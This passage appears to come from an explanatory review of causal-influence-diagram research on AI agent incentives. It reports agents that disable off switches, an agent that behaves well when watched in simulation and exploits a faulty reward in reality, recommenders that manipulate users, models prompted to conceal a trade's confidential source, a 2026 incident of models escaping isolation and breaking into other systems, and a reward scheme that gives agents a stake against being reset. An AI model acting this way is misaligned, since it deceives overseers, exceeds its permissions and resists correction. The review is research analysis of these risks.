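| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. An agent that chose reality and completed the task in both places would average 1.8. The evolution strategy did better because it learned to behave well in the simulation, and the supervisor then let it exploit the faulty reward in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable even though they receive the least reward, because they make the fault obvious to the supervisor.

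Ignoring interference with an agent's actions can also be harmful. In two other environments, with 15 training runs per algorithm, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa usually left an off switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. But Q-learning and virtual Sarsa also drank whisky, which gave a small reward and then made many of their later moves random, while the other two algorithms avoided it. An algorithm that ignores a supervisor's overrides also ignores damage to its control over its actions if the designer models both in the same way.

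Influence diagrams can still explain these results, but each must represent the problem the algorithm in effect solves. The diagram for Q-learning has no arrow from the override to the action, because Q-learning calculates values as if its chosen actions always take place. An analyst who drew only the true environment would predict that Q-learning disables its off switch.

The convergence proofs apply to small tables of values, not to the large neural networks used today. More recent evidence comes from language models. In the 2025 loan experiment with MONA, whether Gemini 1.5 Flash learned to signal nationality also depended on how the researchers trained it.

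### Incentives that stay hidden

An algorithm can also fail to respond to an incentive by accident, and may start responding if somebody changes how it learns. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as if it were not there. The paper studies auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's data caused by its own predictions or behaviour. For example, a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts users' clicks can raise its accuracy by predicting better, as its designers intend, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict.

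Suppose each click changes the recommender's predictions only for that user at that moment. Training then does not reward a recommendation for making users more predictable next week. Now suppose the designers start training several copies and keep whichever is most accurate over a week. Suppose also that one copy predicts 70% of clicks correctly without changing its users, and another predicts 75% because its recommendations have narrowed its users' interests. The designers will keep the second copy, although they have not changed the objective or the users.

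The paper therefore proposes to manage which incentives a learner acts on. A training method that keeps an incentive hidden can discourage a whole class of strategies, such as those that manipulate users' preferences, without designers having to foresee each one. This protection lasts only while that training method is in use. A causal influence diagram complements this approach because it shows the path from recommendations through users to later accuracy, even if the current algorithm doesn't exploit it.

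### What a robust policy reveals about its environment

Experiments like these change one system at a time. A theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* applies to any system that performs well under enough changes to its environment, however it was trained. If we know the system's policy under all of these changes, we can work out the causal structure of its environment.

These changes are local interventions, which apply a function to a variable's value without depending on any other variable, for instance by fixing the value, shifting it by a constant or reversing it. A mixture applies one of several such interventions, each with a given probability. The theorem concerns a system that is given the mixture and always chooses an optimal policy for it. For almost all environments that meet the assumptions below, these policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of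 all the variables that affect utility.

The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the best decision changes. In the earlier grade predictor example, suppose somebody sends every applicant to school 1 and then, with probability $1 - r$, replaces their grade with a low one. Since 80% of applicants at school 1 would otherwise get a high grade, the chance of a high grade is now $0.8r$. The predictor should predict a high grade if this exceeds 0.5, which happens when $r$ is above 0.625. An observer who sees the prediction switch at $r = 0.625$ can calculate that the chance of a high grade at school 1 without the replacement was 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

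The observer repeats this for school 0 by replacing some grades with high ones, and finds that the chance of a high grade there is only 0.2, so school must affect grades. With the school fixed at 1, changing race leaves the switch at 0.625, so race has no direct effect on grades. But when the school varies as usual and is hidden from the predictor, setting race to 1 gives a 0.62 chance of a high grade and moves the switch to about 0.81, so race must affect grades through the school. The observer learns all this from the predictions alone, although race is never an input to the predictor.

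The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The decision must not affect utility through the environment.** The grade predictor satisfies this, but the recommender does not, because its posts change opinions. Most reinforcement learning tasks also fail this condition. The paper expects the result to extend to them, because the assumption mainly serves to simplify the proofs.
- **The best policy must depend on the environment.** If one policy were always best, a system could follow it without knowing anything about its surroundings.
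- **The observer must know the utility function.** Otherwise a switch in the policy could have more than one explanation.
- **The system must cope with every mixture of local interventions on all the variables, including those it cannot observe.** It need not have practised on each of them, but it must choose well once it knows which one is in force.

"Almost all" excludes environments with exact coincidences. For example, suppose utility is $D + Y$, where $Y$ is random with an average of 0, and another variable $X$ affects only how widely $Y$ varies. Changing $X$ then never changes expected utility, so $X$'s effect on $Y$ cannot be inferred from any optimal policy.

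A second theorem covers imperfect systems. Let $\delta$ be the system's maximum loss of expected utility compared with an optimal policy. For small $\delta$, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to $\delta$, and the observer may miss weak causal links. In the grade example, a predictor that loses at most 0.04 in accuracy must switch somewhere between $r = 0.6$ and $r = 0.65$. The observer's estimate of the chance of a high grade at school 1 would then fall between 0.77 and 0.83. The paper reports a test of this on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables each.

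Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can use it to find the best policy under any of these changes, and for other utility functions too. The paper suggests that this might help explain how training on a narrow objective can lead to broad abilities.

According to the paper, a system that meets these conditions "must have learned" a causal model, in the precise sense that its policy contains the same information as one. A huge table with a separate entry for every possible change would also contain that information, though no part of it would resemble a causal graph. Other research has looked for models inside networks. The paper cites work on a small language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered its internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to fit the altered position, even for positions unlike any in its training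 data.

The paper also suggests a practical use for the theorem. Safety methods based on causal models are often hard to apply because nobody knows the right model, but one could be derived from a capable enough system. This would work well for a system with a known objective, such as one that controls a chemical process. It is less helpful for discovering a system's objective, because the calculation starts from the system's utility.

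### What behaviour reveals about goals

If we do not know what a system wants or believes, its behaviour can be ambiguous. Suppose a mouse on an icy floor always heads left, although the cheese is usually on the right. It may want the cheese and wrongly believe that it usually slips to the side opposite the one it heads for. Or it may want to avoid the cheese and know that it usually stays on course. We could distinguish these explanations by putting the mouse on a floor it recognises as dry, where it would head right if it wanted the cheese and left if it wanted to avoid it.

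Arghal and colleagues report that Alexis Bellot and others proved similar limits in 2025. Differences between an agent's internal model and the real environment limit what one can infer about its goals from its behaviour, as do changes that take it outside its training conditions. This is compatible with the theorem about robust agents, because that theorem assumes a known utility and near-optimal behaviour under every change. A real mouse might correct its mistaken belief after a few trials, but a frozen model would keep it.

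Arghal and colleagues cite a positive result from 2016, in which Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that an experimenter who can design new environments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The result assumes that the agent sees its whole environment, pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. Arghal and colleagues consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for language models. They found that even leading models do badly in mazes they can only partly see, and often retrace their steps, so it is hard to tell whether a model lacks the ability or the goal.

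A system may also behave well in a test because doing so serves some other goal. Langlois and Everitt's evolution strategy produced a small example. Anyone who watched the agent only in the simulation would have wrongly expected it to complete the real task honestly.

Asking a language model about its intentions does not solve the problem. Shkolnikov told models to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". At that point every run contained the same text, so the model was in the same state each time and could not have made different choices. Yet when he later asked which option it had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten. When the prompt had stated the secret choice, the models gave that choice about 99.9% probability. Models can thus recall a secret choice stated in the prompt, but they will also report choices they never made.

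A single false answer is also weak evidence of a preference. Language models usually generate words by sampling from calculated probabilities. Shkolnikov found that they sometimes gave a false answer to a factual question even though they had assigned the true one a higher probability. An experimenter who can see those probabilities should therefore measure them directly.

### How many experiments it would take

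With full control over a system and its surroundings, one could run the discovery procedure itself. Its simplest version tests each variable while fixing all the others in every possible combination. If there are $n$ variables with two possible values each, this requires

$$n \times 2^{n-1}$$

experiments. The mouse example has six variables, including the three mechanisms, so it would need 192. A model with 20 variables would need 10,485,760. At one minute each, these would take about 20 years.

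An experimenter who already knows something about the system can use far fewer training runs. In most of these experiments the decision rule is fixed, so the agent has nothing to learn. The agent must adapt only when the experimenter wants to measure its decision rule, and then only the other mechanisms matter, because events in a single trial cannot change the rule. The mouse example has two other mechanisms, so the experimenter must test four combinations, the same combinations of ice and cheese for which the mouse's best choice was worked out earlier. A system with one decision and nine other mechanisms would need 512 training runs, plus further runs to separate ends from means. This is realistic for a small simulation but not for a large language model.

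Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient methods of causal discovery exist. Some exploit the absence of cycles among the ordinary variables, and others can handle the cycles that may occur among mechanisms. These methods are usually faster because they rely on stronger assumptions. Kenton and colleagues' own procedure relies on experiments throughout, and they leave open when one could discover agents from recorded data alone.

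With a language model, an experimenter can replace each training run with a sentence in the prompt. This takes very little compute, but the experimenter then has to show that the model understood the sentence and that the sentence changed nothing else. Shkolnikov's difficulty with the payoffs shows that the model's understanding cannot be assumed.

### Where a model's objective comes from

Even a successful experiment may not show whether an objective comes from the model or the prompt. Shkolnikov's last experiment addresses this with three versions of the trading scenario. A neutral prompt gives the model only its role as Alpha. A second adds the aim of preserving the gains and a rule that the trade will be reversed if the report names a confidential source. The most explicit prompt also supplies the tactic of describing the trade as the result of public analysis.

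Stating the tactic increased the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. If the models could work out the tactic from the aim and the circumstances, the last two prompts should have had similar effects. The gap remained when the models could reason before answering. It was 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen after Shkolnikov removed the part of the reasoning that gave away the answer.

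Shkolnikov concludes only that giving a model an aim is not the same as giving it a strategy. He does not claim that models cannot devise deceptive strategies. The models may also have worked out the tactic but avoided using it until the prompt told them to, in which case the gap reflects obedience more than a lack of ideas.

He then argues more generally, defining agency as behaviour driven by the system's own objective. A model's response depends on its training and its prompt, and random sampling adds no objective. An objective supplied from outside can therefore explain any deceptive behaviour, and he knows of no experiment showing that the objective is the model's own. He applies this argument to the 2026 incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their intended isolation and broke into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. The prompt had set the goal,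 and the surrounding software kept calling the models and returning the results to them. He considers the incident strong evidence of dangerous capabilities and of a control problem, but not of malicious agency.

The argument is a useful warning against reading a motive into every harmful output, but it is too strict as a test of agency. Shkolnikov accepts that bacteria and Venus flytraps have objectives of their own, because their surroundings do not fully specify their internal state. But evolution gave them those objectives, much as training may give a model its own. He also says that if a model stops pursuing a task once the surrounding software is removed, the objective came from outside. If the model continues, he says this establishes nothing, so neither result could count in favour of agency.

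Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, whether something is an agent does not depend on where its objective came from. The source still determines what to fix. If the objective came from the prompt, a developer can rewrite the prompt, but if it came from training, a new prompt may only hide it.

### Giving an agent an incentive on purpose

A company that runs an AI assistant for months may want to create incentives as well as detect them. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) proposes treating such an assistant somewhat like an employee. It would earn a larger computing budget, a stronger model or wider permissions through work that someone has checked. Su argues that an incentive must change what the agent can do, what it gets or what it believes. By this standard, a bonus that the agent can never spend is not an incentive unless the agent believes in it.

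This comes close to the causal definition of an agent, but Su measures something else. He calls a system incentive-responsive if changing one of these resources or controls, $\ell$, changes the return on investment, which is the value of successful work divided by its cost. The measure is

$$\varepsilon_\ell = \frac{\Delta \mathrm{ROI} / \mathrm{ROI}}{\Delta \ell / \ell}.$$

The return can change even if the agent's behavior doesn't. Suppose a thermostat produces 10 units of value for each unit of cost, and its owner then spends 25% more on checking its work, which raises the total cost by 10%. The return falls from 10 to about 9.1, so the measure is −9.1% / 25%, or about −0.36. By this definition, the thermostat responds to incentives. A better measure would compare what the agent does before and after the change.

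Su reports 240 runs with two language models on 60 tasks. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. A policy that allocated more computing resources where they were needed raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, but it cost 4.8 times as much, so success per unit of cost on those tasks fell by about two thirds. A system with no goals may also do better with more computing power, so the improvement does not show that the models responded to an incentive. An experiment could test for a response to incentives by giving one group of agents the extra resources unconditionally, making another group earn them, and comparing how the two groups behave while their resources are equal.

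A larger simulation gave stronger results. Over 20 runs of 3,000 tasks each, the full scheme raised the return from 7.09 to 16.67 and cut the share of false claims of success from 33% to 12%. But the simulated agents choose their effort by maximising a formula that already includes bonuses and future rewards. The simulation can therefore be used to compare schemes for agents that respond to incentives, but not to show that language models are such agents.

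If they were, the scheme would carry a risk that a causal influence diagram can show. Su wants an agent's future resources to depend on its keeping the same identity and memory, so that it has a reason to work well over the long term. A path then leads from the agent's decisions, through whether its owner replaces or resets it, to its utility, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on being replaced or reset. Su recognises that such schemes must limit incentives for self-preservation, but this scheme depends on the agent losing future resources if it is replaced or reset.
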